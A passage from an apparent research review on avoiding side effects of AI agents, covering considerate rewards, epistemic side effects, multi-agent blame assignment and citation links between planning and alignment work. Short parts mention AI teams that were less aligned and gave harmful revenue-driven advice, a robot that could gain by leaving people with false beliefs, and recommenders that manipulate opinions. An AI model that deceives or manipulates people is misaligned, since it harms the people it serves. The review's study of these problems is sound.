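The researchers then compared three learning agents in four kitchen scenarios. The first considered only its own task. The second used a method based on Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward, which has the agent imagine doing the next person's task itself. The third, the considerate agent, used the expected value for the actual next person. Each entry gives the extra steps for the agent and then for the next person.

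| Scenario | Task only | Own future abilities | Next person's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, food spoils unless the agent takes one step to close the fridge. The agent and the next person have the same abilities, so it makes no difference whose future the agent considers. In Peanut, the next person has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. An agent without an allergy cleans the kitchen in one step and leaves it unusable for that person. Salt is a small version of the tall-robot example. A tall agent may return the salt to the top shelf, where a shorter person needs an extra step to get it. In Cookies, both agents that look ahead turn on the oven for the next person.

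These scenarios show that the distinction matters, but the researchers designed them to show this. Their version of Krakovna and colleagues' method also leaves out the reference agent that removes the incentive to interfere. Without discounting, that simplified method is a special case of the new formula in which every value function belongs to the agent itself.

Other experiments varied the caring coefficient. In Craft-World, a grid modeled on Minecraft, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. With α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves without returning the key, so the second cannot make its box. A small positive value is enough for the first agent to return it, which takes little extra effort. At higher values, it also carries materials to the factory for the second agent. This extra work lowers the first agent's reward by more than it raises the second's, so their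 average reward falls.

In another example, an agent must choose where to leave a mail-room key that five other agents may need. Two of them can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter a more distant common area. The agent chooses Room 1 when α₂ is 1, Room 2 when it is 5, and the common area when it is 25. The coefficient limits how many extra steps the agent will take to make the key available to more agents. The next agent has a 40 percent chance of being able to get the key in Room 1 and an 80 percent chance in Room 2. Ignoring discounting, an agent with α₂ = 5 will therefore take up to 0.4 × 5 = 2 extra steps to leave it in Room 2. The common area raises the chance by another 20 points, which justifies up to 5 more steps when α₂ is 25.

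Consideration for one agent can also harm another. In a third grid, agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, each trampling counts as a loss of 200 points, so agent 1 gives up 50 points to build a fence. The fence forces agent 3 to take a longer route too.

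Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recognize that a robot with wrong beliefs about what others value may fail to help them or may do harm. The rewards of different agents may also be on very different scales, and it is hard to choose coefficients that make them comparable. Because the penalty comes only at the end, an agent might avoid finishing. They prove that this cannot happen with the expected value if every step has a cost, there is no discounting, and the agent has some way to finish. Someone could also set the coefficients so that the agent deliberately makes others worse off.

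### Side effects on beliefs

A robot can cause trouble by changing what people believe, even if it leaves every object usable. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in some agent's knowledge or beliefs that the objective did not explicitly specify. In the paper, knowledge must be true, so a person can lose knowledge without changing their mind. For example, if you believe there is cake in the fridge and someone secretly eats it, you still believe the cake is there, but you no longer know it.

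A robot can create false beliefs by giving wrong information, by doing something that others misinterpret, or by changing things secretly. It can cause ignorance by moving objects to places that nobody knows about. Even a true belief can do harm. Klassen and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wrongly thinks the mall is closed during a pandemic. If a virtual assistant corrects him, he may go there and get infected. Klassen and colleagues think epistemic side effects may be harder to avoid than physical ones because nobody can directly observe another agent's beliefs.

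To deal with some of these effects, they adapted the reward from *Be Considerate*. The earlier formula gives each state one value for the next person. This does not work when the person sees only part of the kitchen, because what they do depends on what they have seen. The new formula uses V(h, s), the reward that the person can expect in state s after the observations h. When the robot finishes, it receives

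α₁r(s, a, s′) + γα₂E[V(h, s′)],

where E is the average over the value functions that the person might have. The observations determine what the person will do, and the actual state determines what will happen when they do it.

The experiments used a kitchen with two cupboards, where the robot cooks first and a person comes in afterward. The person has not watched the robot and can't see inside closed cupboards. The researchers tested the new method, a robot that ignored the person, and a robot that considered the person but assumed the person could see everything. The table gives the person's loss in each test.

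| Test | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot allows for limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person wants dishes from the right cupboard | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: the person wants utensils from the corner cupboard | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: like A, but the person checks only one cupboard | Task impossible | 0 | 0 |
| D: the floor is wet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: the right cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

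In the cupboard tests, the robot needs both dishes and utensils and does not know which the person will want. It would finish fastest by putting everything in the corner cupboard. The right cupboard would be more convenient for the person if they could see everything. A robot that allows for the person's limited knowledge returns each item to where the person expects it, at an extra cost of 4.

In test D, the shortest route knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign. Without the sign, the person will assume the floor is dry and will slip, so the robot goes around the sign at a cost of 2. In test E, if the cupboard were left open, the person would see the food but not that it has expired, so the robot takes one step to close the door.

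The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand and gave the person's reward about four times the weight of the robot's. A household robot would have to learn these policies, perhaps by inferring people's objectives from their behavior.

Test E also exposes a difficulty with the formula, because the robot protects the person by keeping a true fact from them. The formula counts beliefs only through the actions that follow from them, so the robot could also gain by leaving someone with a false belief if it expected that belief to lead them to a better choice. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly penalize false beliefs, and they want future systems to represent beliefs explicitly. But a blanket penalty would not always match what people accept, since parents tell their children about the tooth fairy.

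Modeling beliefs is difficult in itself. Classical logics of belief assume that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but people forget things and miss obvious conclusions. The researchers suggest that one might ask a sufficiently advanced language model what people would believe in a given situation.

### Harm from acting at the same time

In all of these experiments, others wait until the agent has finished. The 2021 preprint by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), *Be Considerate*, also includes a reward for agents that act simultaneously:

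α₁r₁(s, a, s′) + Σ αᵢE[rᵢ(s, a, s′)],

where rᵢ is the reward of another agent i. The acting agent now receives a share of what it believes the others gain or lose at every step. If it carries a tool around for its whole shift, for example, it loses reward whenever someone else needs that tool. But it is still the only agent that adapts, and the others keep to fixed policies.

This does not suit cases where several agents could each prevent the harm and none causes it alone. Saisubramanian and colleagues had listed side effects among multiple agents as an open question in 2020. They noted that these settings might also allow new remedies, because one agent may be able to reverse what another has done.

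Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, describe robots that push boxes in adjoining areas. Some floors produce loud noise, but only when neighboring robots push at the same time. The total penalty is a sum over small groups of robots:

R_N(s, a) = Σ R_l(s_l, a_l),

where s_l and a_l are the states and actions of the robots in group l. The robots learn these penalties from a person who approves or rejects joint actions. Each robot then discards actions that would cost its own task more than the slack allows, and neighbors jointly choose among what remains.

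In two simulated domains, the coordinated method worked better than methods without coordination, including one in which each robot learned separately from an equal share of its group's penalty. However, the coordinated method requires a map of which robots affect one another, and it assumes that side effects appear immediately and that human feedback contains no errors.

### Dividing the blame

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* objects that this kind of coordination becomes intractable in large problems. Its authors, Pulkit Rustagi and Sandhya Saisubramanian, instead have a central program divide the joint penalty among the robots, after which each robot can plan by itself. Their method is called RECON, for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors, and has four steps:

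1. Each robot finds the best plan for its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A monitor estimates the total penalty when all the plans run together.
3. If the penalty is above a set tolerance, the program assigns each robot a share of the blame.
4. The robots plan again, with their tasks first and their shares of the blame second.

To assign blame, the program calculates how much lower the penalty would have been if one robot had acted differently while the others acted the same. It varies only features that robots can change and that determine the harm. In a warehouse where robots with large shelves may block a corridor that people need, it varies the size of a robot's shelf but not the robot's location. It uses only alternatives that the robots could have reached.

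Let R_N(s) be the penalty in the current joint state, R* the highest possible penalty, and min R_N(s′) the lowest penalty that robot i could have brought about. The program calculates

bᵢ = ½[R* + ε + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′)],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Robot i's share of the blame is then

Bᵢ = R_N(s) · bᵢ / Σ bⱼ.

Suppose the penalty is 10 whenever two or more large shelves are in the corridor, and 0 otherwise. Robots A and B are there with large shelves, and robot C has a small one. If either A or B had carried a small shelf instead, the penalty would have been 0, so each has b = ½(10 + 10) = 10. Nothing C could have carried would have reduced the penalty, so it has b = ½(10 + 0) = 5. The total is 25, which gives A and B a blame of 4 each and C a blame of 2.

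C therefore receives a fifth of the blame for harm it did not cause and could not have prevented, and may avoid the corridor for no benefit. Rustagi and Saisubramanian claim only that robots already doing their best receive less blame than others. A and B also have equal reason to change their plans, although only one of them needs to.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, an older paper by Friedenberg and Halpern, defines blame for a group and then divides it among individuals. It does this with the Shapley value, a standard tool of cooperative game theory that averages what each member adds to every possible combination of the others. In the corridor example, this gives A and B 5 each and C nothing. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional robot, reaching about 10³⁰ for 100 robots, so RECON's rougher division is much easier to calculate.

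The blame also applies only to the original plans. If the robots avoid one corridor, they may crowd into another where no robot has been blamed yet. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model to predict each robot's blame in new situations. In one version, the training data include the alternatives that the program considered when assigning blame.

### Tests of blame assignment

In a test with two real TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots, the map made some side effects unavoidable. The table gives the average percentage of side-effect states that the robots encountered.

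| Method | Side-effect states encountered |
|---|---|
| Ignore side effects | 40.33% |
| Difference reward | 38.86% |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% |
| RECON with a trained model and alternatives | 10.33% |

The difference reward is an established way to measure how much one agent contributes to a joint result. The considerate reward comes from *Be Considerate*, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted it so that several agents could act at once. They attribute the adapted version's poor result to the joint penalty being smaller when there are few robots, which makes each robot less careful. This result is weak evidence against the original method, which was designed for a single agent whose successors act later.

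The researchers also simulated robots that collect samples near coral, cook in a kitchen and move shelves in a warehouse. With 25 robots, the researchers reduced side effects considerably by changing only some of the robots' plans, starting with the robots assigned the most blame. When they changed half the plans in later tests, RECON led to lower penalties than the other methods.

With 100 robots, the version with a trained model and alternatives took 5.7 minutes for the sample collectors, 19 for the warehouse and 288 for the kitchen. The considerate reward took 1.1, 9.1 and 121.3 minutes respectively. Although nearly five hours for the kitchen is slow, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, so RECON avoids the steep growth that comes with the Shapley value.

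RECON assumes that the monitor already has a model of the side effects and their penalties, from its designers or from human feedback. It also assumes that each robot's movements and task reward do not depend on what the others do. Two warehouse robots would break this assumption if they blocked each other's way, as could easily happen in a narrow corridor. Because tasks come first, the robots may still cause harm if they cannot do their tasks optimally without it.

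The paper appeared at ICRA, a large robotics conference, in May 2025. That month, in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi (2025) connected it with the group's work on priorities that change with the situation. He argued that likely side effects create a separate context in which the robots adjust their behavior. Rustagi had started to study contexts that change over time and that robots can only partly observe, so they must work out together which one applies. He also planned to study robots that prevent one another from finishing their tasks because their priorities differ.

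### Counterparts in alignment research

Alignment research has close counterparts to *Be Considerate*. In 2019, Bussmann and colleagues presented empathic Q-learning at an AI safety workshop. Their agent estimates how another agent will fare from the reward it would itself receive in the other's place. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that this works only if the two agents share at least some goals. Du and colleagues had an AI assistant increase a person's empowerment, a measure of control over the environment, without first working out the person's goal. In some tests, this helped more than trying to infer the goal. But empowerment may depend on features that nobody wants to control, much like the air molecules in Krakovna's objection to AUP.

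Researchers had also discussed AI's effects on beliefs before anyone called them side effects. Klassen and colleagues cite work on recommender systems that keep users engaged by manipulating their opinions, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's concern that misinformation and persuasive AI could make humanity less rational. Their 2023 paper brings these cases under one definition and connects them with methods for preventing physical side effects such as broken vases.

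The nearest counterpart for harm that arises in groups is *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026). Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, describes an AI organization as a system of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. The study compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in two settings, a consultancy and a software team. The teams were better at achieving business goals but less aligned.

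The consultancy had ten scenarios derived from recent US federal enforcement actions. In each, maximizing revenue conflicts with protecting people or society. In one, a regional bank asks for new loan products that would increase its margins.

The harm here has a different cause than in the warehouse problem. RECON's robots do little or no harm alone, and their models leave out the effects of their joint actions. In the consultancy, the conflict is part of the task, so even a single agent can give harmful advice. Blame would also be harder to assign in the consultancy. The warehouse program can recalculate the penalty with a smaller shelf, but a harmful loan proposal may have passed through several agents, and a change in what one agent wrote might have changed what the others wrote.

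## Who cites whom and which ideas crossed over

The planning researchers who tried to protect other agents' abilities started from ideas in alignment research, and said so in their publications. Reference lists, acknowledgments and records of talks give some evidence of how often each field borrowed from the other.

### Eight papers and their citations

The table covers eight papers from 2018 to 2026, three from planning and five from alignment. All are about side effects or impact penalties, including an overview from each side. They are not a random sample, and eight papers are too few to estimate a general citation rate. A citation of the other side counts only if the cited work is about side effects or a closely related safety problem.

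| Paper | Side | What it cites from the other side | How it uses that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | Planning | The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and work on learning rewards | Adapts its example as a test problem |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2020 overview | Planning | Six alignment methods | Describes and rates each one |
| Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | Planning | Amodei and colleagues, relative reachability, AUP, future tasks | Names the three methods as its inspiration |
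| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Alignment | Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper | Describes it in a sentence and lists it among work that AUP unifies |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Alignment | The same 2018 paper | Describes it briefly and raises an objection |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2021 | Alignment | Two papers by Zhang's group and two by Saisubramanian's | Summarizes them and uses one in a proposal |
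| *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, 2022 | Alignment | None | None |
| Overman and Bayati, 2026 | Alignment | None | None |

All three planning papers draw substantially on alignment research. Three of the five alignment papers cite planning work, but mostly in their related-work sections, and the other two cite none.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* cites no planning research on side effects among its 15 references, though it does cite a 1987 paper on how hard Markov decision processes are to solve. This is surprising because the paper's agent is in much the same position as Zhang and colleagues' robot.

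Overman and Bayati draw only on alignment work when they discuss side effects, from Amodei and colleagues to AUP. Theirs is the only 2026 paper in the table, so it is weak evidence of what researchers on language-model agents usually cite. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, another 2026 paper, also discusses AUP and future-task rewards.

The paper by Amodei et al. comes closest to a common starting point, since seven of the eight papers cite it, all except the 2022 alignment paper. Krakovna et al. and Lindner et al. also cite McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 paper on the frame problem. None of the three planning papers cites it, although planning descends much more directly from that work than alignment does.

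### How each side describes the other

Amodei and colleagues offered a penalty on change as one of several possible remedies for side effects. But Zhang and colleagues describe them as penalizing all side effects, and contrast this with their own agent, which can communicate with its user.

Turner and colleagues call Zhang's method a "whitelisted constraint scheme", meaning that the agent may change only what is on an approved list. They object that designers may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints. The label is fair, but it omits the main contribution of the 2018 paper, which was to have the robot ask its user questions.

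Krakovna and colleagues object that the designer has to supply the features. They make the same objection to Shah and colleagues' method, which comes from alignment research.

Zhang's robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Lindner and colleagues call its questions "maximally informative", but the two criteria can select different questions. Suppose the robot is completely unsure about a box and nearly sure about a carpet. Asking about the box gives more information, but the answer hardly matters if moving the box would save almost no time. The 2018 method also doesn't assign probabilities to the user's answers, so it can't measure how informative a question is.

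The planners' overview gives a much fuller account of alignment research. Saisubramanian and colleagues group methods by technique instead of by community. For example, they put their own slack method beside inverse reward design, a 2017 method by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the agent treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer intended. Both methods correct the agent's model, but only inverse reward design assumes that the reward may be wrong.

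The overview rates ten methods on seven properties of the side effects they address: how severe the effects are, how often they occur, whether they are reversible, whether they are avoidable, whether they are deterministic, whether the agent can observe them, and whether they stop it from finishing its task. For each method, the table below omits the properties that make no difference to it. "Task still possible" means that the side effect does not stop the agent from finishing.

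| Method | Side | Side effects it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Alignment | Irreversible, frequent, deterministic |
| Relative reachability | Alignment | Observable, task still possible |
| Preferences inferred from the starting state | Alignment | Irreversible, frequent, deterministic, observable, task still possible |
| AUP in gridworlds | Alignment | Irreversible, avoidable, frequent, deterministic, task still possible |
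| AUP in SafeLife | Alignment | Frequent, deterministic |
| Future tasks | Alignment | Not safety-critical, observable |
| Locked features, 2018 | Planning | Irreversible, avoidable, deterministic, observable, task still possible |
| Search for a safe plan, 2020 | Planning | Irreversible, deterministic, observable |
| Learned penalty with slack | Planning | Not safety-critical, irreversible, frequent, deterministic, task still possible |
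| Environment shaping | Planning | Frequent, deterministic, task still possible |

By this measure, the three most general methods are all impact penalties or option-preserving rewards from alignment research. However, the ratings don't measure how much human help a method needs or whether it works outside a small test world. The overview's text does say that relative reachability is hard to apply beyond gridworlds and that its results depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

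Some of the ratings are also hard to reconcile with the text. Saisubramanian and colleagues rate both versions of AUP as indifferent to whether the agent can observe the side effect, but they also write that AUP assumes a state representation good enough to calculate how far the agent has deviated.

The overview describes future-task rewards as a way to minimize "interference with future tasks". Krakovna and colleagues use "interference" differently, for what the agent does when it takes away the sushi, and they added a baseline policy to remove the incentive for it. The difference in wording makes it easy to miss that the overview mentions neither the incentive nor the remedy. A planning researcher who relied on the overview would learn that baselines matter but not why.

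### Funding and meetings

Alignment funding supported one of the first planning papers on side effects. Zhang and colleagues thank the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's money came through the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Singh presented the work at the "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" workshop in 2017, the year before it appeared at IJCAI.

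The paper is therefore poor evidence that planners came to the problem independently, but we can't tell from the acknowledgment whether the funding influenced the choice of topic. The two later planning papers in the table had other funders. The Semiconductor Research Corporation supported the overview, and Canadian research programs and Microsoft Research funded Klassen and colleagues.

People in the alignment community were discussing Zhang's paper by May 2018. In *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, a session in the Cambridge University series "Engineering Safe AI", Garriga Alonso (2018) presented it alongside Armstrong and Levinstein's work on low impact. The announcement said Zhang's method was reasonably efficient to compute but applied only to factored MDPs with discrete states, did not cover every kind of side effect, and needed human feedback that probably would not scale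 well. It described Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals as harder to compute and less ready for use. The session was meant to use both papers as a starting point for better measures of side effects.

The planners' overview also reached alignment readers through Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest. Shah wrote that an agent's model can poorly represent human preferences, the dynamics of the environment or the features that matter. This reading of "incomplete model" is broader than the one in many planning papers, and it brings the planners' diagnosis close to the usual one in alignment.

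The summary also says that no principled methods exist for trading off the task against side effects, and it omits the slack, which the overview presents as a way to handle that tradeoff. Shah added no opinion of the overview, but this is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because other papers in the same issue received none either.

In December 2023, Sheila McIlraith presented the work of Klassen and colleagues on epistemic side effects in a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organization. She credited Krakovna and Turner with studying physical side effects, and argued that effects on beliefs were a largely unacknowledged threat to AI safety. In one of her examples, a driver hears "turn right", wrongly assumes that the passenger has checked for cyclists, and hits one. The talk brought the idea to alignment researchers, but it is not evidence that any of them used it.

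Alignment researchers seem to have closer contact with each other than with planners. Krakovna and colleagues thank Turner, Armstrong and Shah for comments on drafts, and *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) also thanks Shah. Neither paper thanks any of the planners whose work appears in the table. Shah had summarized the planners' overview, so at least one person who commented on the 2022 paper knew of their research.

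### What planners took from alignment

Planning researchers began by borrowing alignment researchers' statement of the problem. Zhang and colleagues based their example of a house with carpets, boxes and doors on one in a paper by Amodei and colleagues. Klassen and colleagues quote that paper's warning about objectives that ignore most of the environment, and say they want to bring the problem to symbolic planning researchers.

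Klassen and colleagues also adapted the penalty on any difference from the starting state. Amodei and colleagues had dismissed this penalty as "very naive" because it encourages interference, a serious difficulty for alignment researchers. Klassen and colleagues could keep the simple baseline because classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the planning agent acts, so interference hardly shows up. If nobody else can eat the sushi while the agent works, the agent has no reason to take it away.

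The most productive idea that planning took from alignment was preserving future options. Klassen and colleagues name relative reachability, AUP and future-task rewards as their high-level inspiration, and ask whose options an agent should preserve. They also cite Turner's *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that had informally discussed taking other agents' abilities into account. Without that citation, readers of the conference literature could easily have concluded that planning researchers came up with that idea.

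Klassen and colleagues wrote that they wanted to bring the idea of protecting other agents "from planning to reinforcement learning", and members of the group did so in *Be Considerate*. The idea had started in a forum post about learning agents, moved to symbolic planning, and then returned, with exact definitions, to work on learning agents. None of the later alignment papers in the table cites *Be Considerate*.

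Planning researchers did not adopt AUP's penalty on gains in ability. Their scores count only goals or policies that the agent has blocked. In their setting, the agent carries out a fixed plan and then stops, and nobody tries to correct it along the way, so penalizing gains would have had little purpose.

### What alignment took from planning

The clearest borrowing in the other direction is Lindner and colleagues' untested suggestion that an agent could ask its designer for feedback when the impact penalty is high. They cited Zhang's work as an example of learning which side effects people accept.

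The frame problem is a looser case of borrowing from planning, since it belongs to the older study of reasoning about actions. Krakovna and colleagues used it as an analogy but adopted none of the technical solutions that planners use, such as the frame assumption in STRIPS.

Turner and colleagues claim that AUP captures and unifies several earlier concepts, including the avoidance of side effects in Zhang's paper. The unification is only partial, because in the carpet example Zhang's robot will not dirty an unknown carpet however large the reward, whereas an AUP agent will if the reward exceeds the penalty.

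### Weld and Etzioni's "don't disturb" and "restore"

Planning researchers proposed a way to prevent side effects more than twenty years before the 2016 paper. In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. The paper is about software agents that carry out requests on a computer. An agent told to free up disk space, for instance, might delete files its user needs.

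Weld and Etzioni did not try to define harm in general. They let people give the planner two kinds of instruction about a condition C, such as "this file exists":

- "Don't disturb C" means that if C is true at the start, it must stay true after every step of the plan.
- "Restore C" means that if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, though the agent may make it false in between.

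An agent under a "restore" instruction could decompress a file to read it, as long as it compressed the file again afterward. Neither "restore" nor "don't disturb" requires the agent to fix things that were already wrong. If a private file is readable by everyone at the start, an agent told "don't disturb" does not have to protect it.

In the carpet example, the robot would take the long route under either instruction, because its wheels leave permanent dirt. If it could clean the carpet, "restore" would allow it to cross and then clean up, while "don't disturb" would still forbid crossing. The choice between the two instructions would then depend on whether a temporarily dirty carpet does harm, as it might if guests are in the room.

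Zhang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same distinction as Weld and Etzioni. Their locked features resemble conditions under "don't disturb", and their "revertible" features, such as a door that the robot closes behind it, resemble conditions under "restore". They add a way to proceed when the user has not said which features need protection. Weld and Etzioni's instructions would not protect a vase that nobody thought to mention.

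Amodei and colleagues mentioned the 1994 paper in 2016 as an early call to formalize Asimov's law that dealt mainly with classical planning. The three planning papers in the table took up the problem Amodei and colleagues posed, but none of them cites the 1994 paper. Zhang and colleagues do cite Weld, but for a 2012 paper about planning problems with dead ends. The four alignment papers from 2020 onward do not cite the 1994 paper either, and Turner and colleagues do not mention it in their account of prior work.

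### Other ideas that stayed where they were

Alignment researchers have struggled to set the weight of an impact penalty, and the slack could have helped. In the carpet example, a user can judge directly whether a slack of 4 is acceptable, but would find it hard to judge a relative reachability weight of 8 without knowing how the penalty behaves.

Lindner and colleagues came close to connecting penalty weights with slack. They note that a penalty weight can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the factor that multiplies a constraint when it is moved into the objective. An agent that maximizes reward minus a weighted penalty may then choose the same behavior as one that maximizes reward under a fixed limit on impact. Slack instead limits the loss on the task while the agent minimizes side effects. Lindner and colleagues summarize the slack method earlier in their paper but do not return to it when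 they discuss weights.

Overman and Bayati's rule for adjusting the weight comes from conformal decision theory, a statistical approach to controlling average losses. The rule limits only how often the agent does harm, and the slack limits only the loss on the task, though a user might reasonably want to limit both.

Alignment researchers also made little use of the planners' experiments with feedback. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well an agent could learn to avoid side effects from human oversight. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein published their comparison of feedback types the same year, so Krakovna and colleagues could not have made much use of it. Lindner and colleagues are the only later alignment researchers to cite the comparison, and they don't discuss what the experiments found.

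### Explanations for the imbalance

Timing explains much of the citation pattern. Planners could cite the 2016 paper from the start, but Turner and colleagues had little planning work on side effects to cite in 2019. By 2021 there was more, and Lindner and colleagues cited four planning papers. The planning literature was larger still when the 2022 and 2026 papers appeared, so timing cannot explain why they cite none of it.

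Separate venues are a weaker explanation, because the two communities had a regular chance to meet at IJCAI. The conference published Zhang's paper in 2018 and the slack method in 2020. Its safety workshop included relative reachability in 2019, and another of its workshops included a preliminary version of the paper by Klassen and colleagues in 2021. The alignment papers of 2019 and 2020 also show that alignment researchers knew of at least one planning paper.

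Alignment researchers' published objections point to a difference in methods. Turner and colleagues did not want to depend on a complete set of constraints, and Krakovna and colleagues did not want designers to have to supply features. Garriga Alonso doubted that the necessary human feedback would scale. These are good reasons not to adopt Zhang's method for a very capable agent in an open environment, but weaker reasons to ignore the slack in Saisubramanian's method. The slack does not require a list of features, although the rest of the method still depends on human feedback.

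Alignment researchers also had their own methods for learning from people. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the likely future tasks from human feedback, citing a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on training agents from human preferences. Lindner and colleagues cite the same paper when they discuss asking people for information. Researchers who already have a familiar tool have less reason to look for one in another field, even if that field has studied the particular problem more closely.

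*AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, a 2020 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, offers a broader explanation. The Alignment Newsletter summarized it in the same issue as the planners' overview. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues divided AI into 14 categories of technique, including planning and scheduling, and 10 kinds of system, such as agents and swarms. They compared how much attention each received in AI research generally and in safety research. They found that safety research took up new paradigms about five years after they emerged and tended to neglect paradigms that were not dominant.

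This fits the imbalance fairly well, since reinforcement learning and then language models attracted much more attention than symbolic planning. But the study measured attention to techniques, not citations between groups, and it defined safety research very broadly. The techniques also overlap here. Zhang's and Saisubramanian's groups both use Markov decision processes, the same mathematical framework as reinforcement learning, so their results were in a form that reinforcement learning researchers already knew.

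Shah questioned whether such neglect is a mistake. Commenting on the study, he suggested that a paradigm with 50 percent of research might account for 80 percent of future deployments, and so could deserve 80 percent of safety research. He added that it might be more efficient to wait and see which paradigm becomes dominant than to spread safety research across paradigms in advance. This is a reasonable argument about where to put new work, but a less convincing reason to leave existing work unread, because reading a paper on the slack takes an afternoon and the idea does not depend on symbolic planning.

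Planners themselves stopped citing Weld and Etzioni in this context, so neglect of minor paradigms cannot explain why the paper was overlooked. Its title refers to Asimov and not to side effects, so a simpler explanation may be that researchers who searched for the newer term missed it.
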